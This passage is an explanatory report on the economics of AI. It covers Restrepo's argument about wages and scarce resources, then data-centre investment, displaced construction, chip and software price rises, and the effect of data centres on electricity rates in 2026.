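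These results depend on strong assumptions. AI must be able to do all valuable work at a finite cost, computing power must grow without limit, and competitive markets must pay everyone what they add to output. For total wages not to fall, computing power and human skill must also be the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production needs another scarce resource, because workers who wanted to carry on as before would have to compete with machines for it. A farming community, for example, could not separate from the automated economy if it could not afford land or fuel.

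Restrepo thinks the danger to human consumption is limited, since AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and people would earn more from the land they own. Higher land income would not help a city tenant, though, and it would not protect a farmer who owns her fields if a rival seized them. The argument also assumes competitive markets. Wartime governments overrode markets, so that assumption is least plausible in the kind of rivalry where people would most need protection. Restrepo suggests sharing the gains through a universal income or by treating computing power as a public resource.

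### AI investment and household prices in 2026

AI companies already compete with households and other firms for power, chips and builders, but on a much smaller scale. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) estimates American spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) reports a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that this buildout will average 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than earlier booms in railways, highways or telecommunications. That is about an eighth of the 30 percent that rivals could take from an economy that was not growing.

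By the third quarter of 2026, investment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. Using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, Furman estimates that this extra investment raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, mostly because about three quarters of it went on imports. Including the stock market boom doubles the effect to 0.6 percent. In *What If?*, Furman cautions that the model tends to show small responses and handles supply chains poorly.

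So far the AI buildout seems to have displaced other investment more than consumption. Private investment outside data centres and their equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, after adjusting for costs, spending on building factories fell 22 percent, and spending on building offices and warehouses fell 13 percent each. Brainard (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Structural Shifts and Monetary Policy* that AI companies' demand for capital can make borrowing more expensive, so other industries invest less. Higher interest rates also discourage house-building. Factory construction may have fallen for other reasons too, so these figures do not measure how much investment AI displaced.

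Data centres have driven up the price of memory chips, and Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Federal Reserve blog, reports that manufacturers of some electronics are passing this cost on to consumers. Software prices have also risen, and *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that these increases together raised overall inflation. This fits Binder's expectation that physical goods would become more expensive at the start of a boom, though the boom could end without leading to an automated economy.

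The evidence on electricity bills is mixed. *Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the arrival of data centres raised residential rates by 2.1 percent between 2010 and 2024, but *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) finds that their growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered residential rates by 6 percent. A new data centre can lower rates by sharing the fixed costs of a grid with spare capacity, but it can raise them if the grid is full and needs new lines and power plants. Meeks and colleagues also find smaller price increases where utilities made better use of their existing capacity.

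Spare capacity is now running out in some regions. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) estimate in *Processing Power* that data centres had raised wholesale electricity prices by 6.9 percent nationally by 2025 and by 15 percent in northern Virginia, where many are located. They expect the national effect to reach 12.3 percent by 2028. Household bills rise by a smaller percentage because they also cover the cost of the local grid.

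In July 2026 American households paid an average of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to official figures in EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). For a home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, the estimated 2.1 percent increase from data centres comes to about $3.40. Zhou and colleagues calculate that the announced Texas data centres would add 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in the summer months, or nearly $15 a month for the same home. Letting companies build gas plants beside the data centres would reduce the increase to about $8. Companies may never build some of the announced projects, so the real increase could be smaller.

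CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports on a study that found that poorer rural households bear a disproportionate share of these costs.
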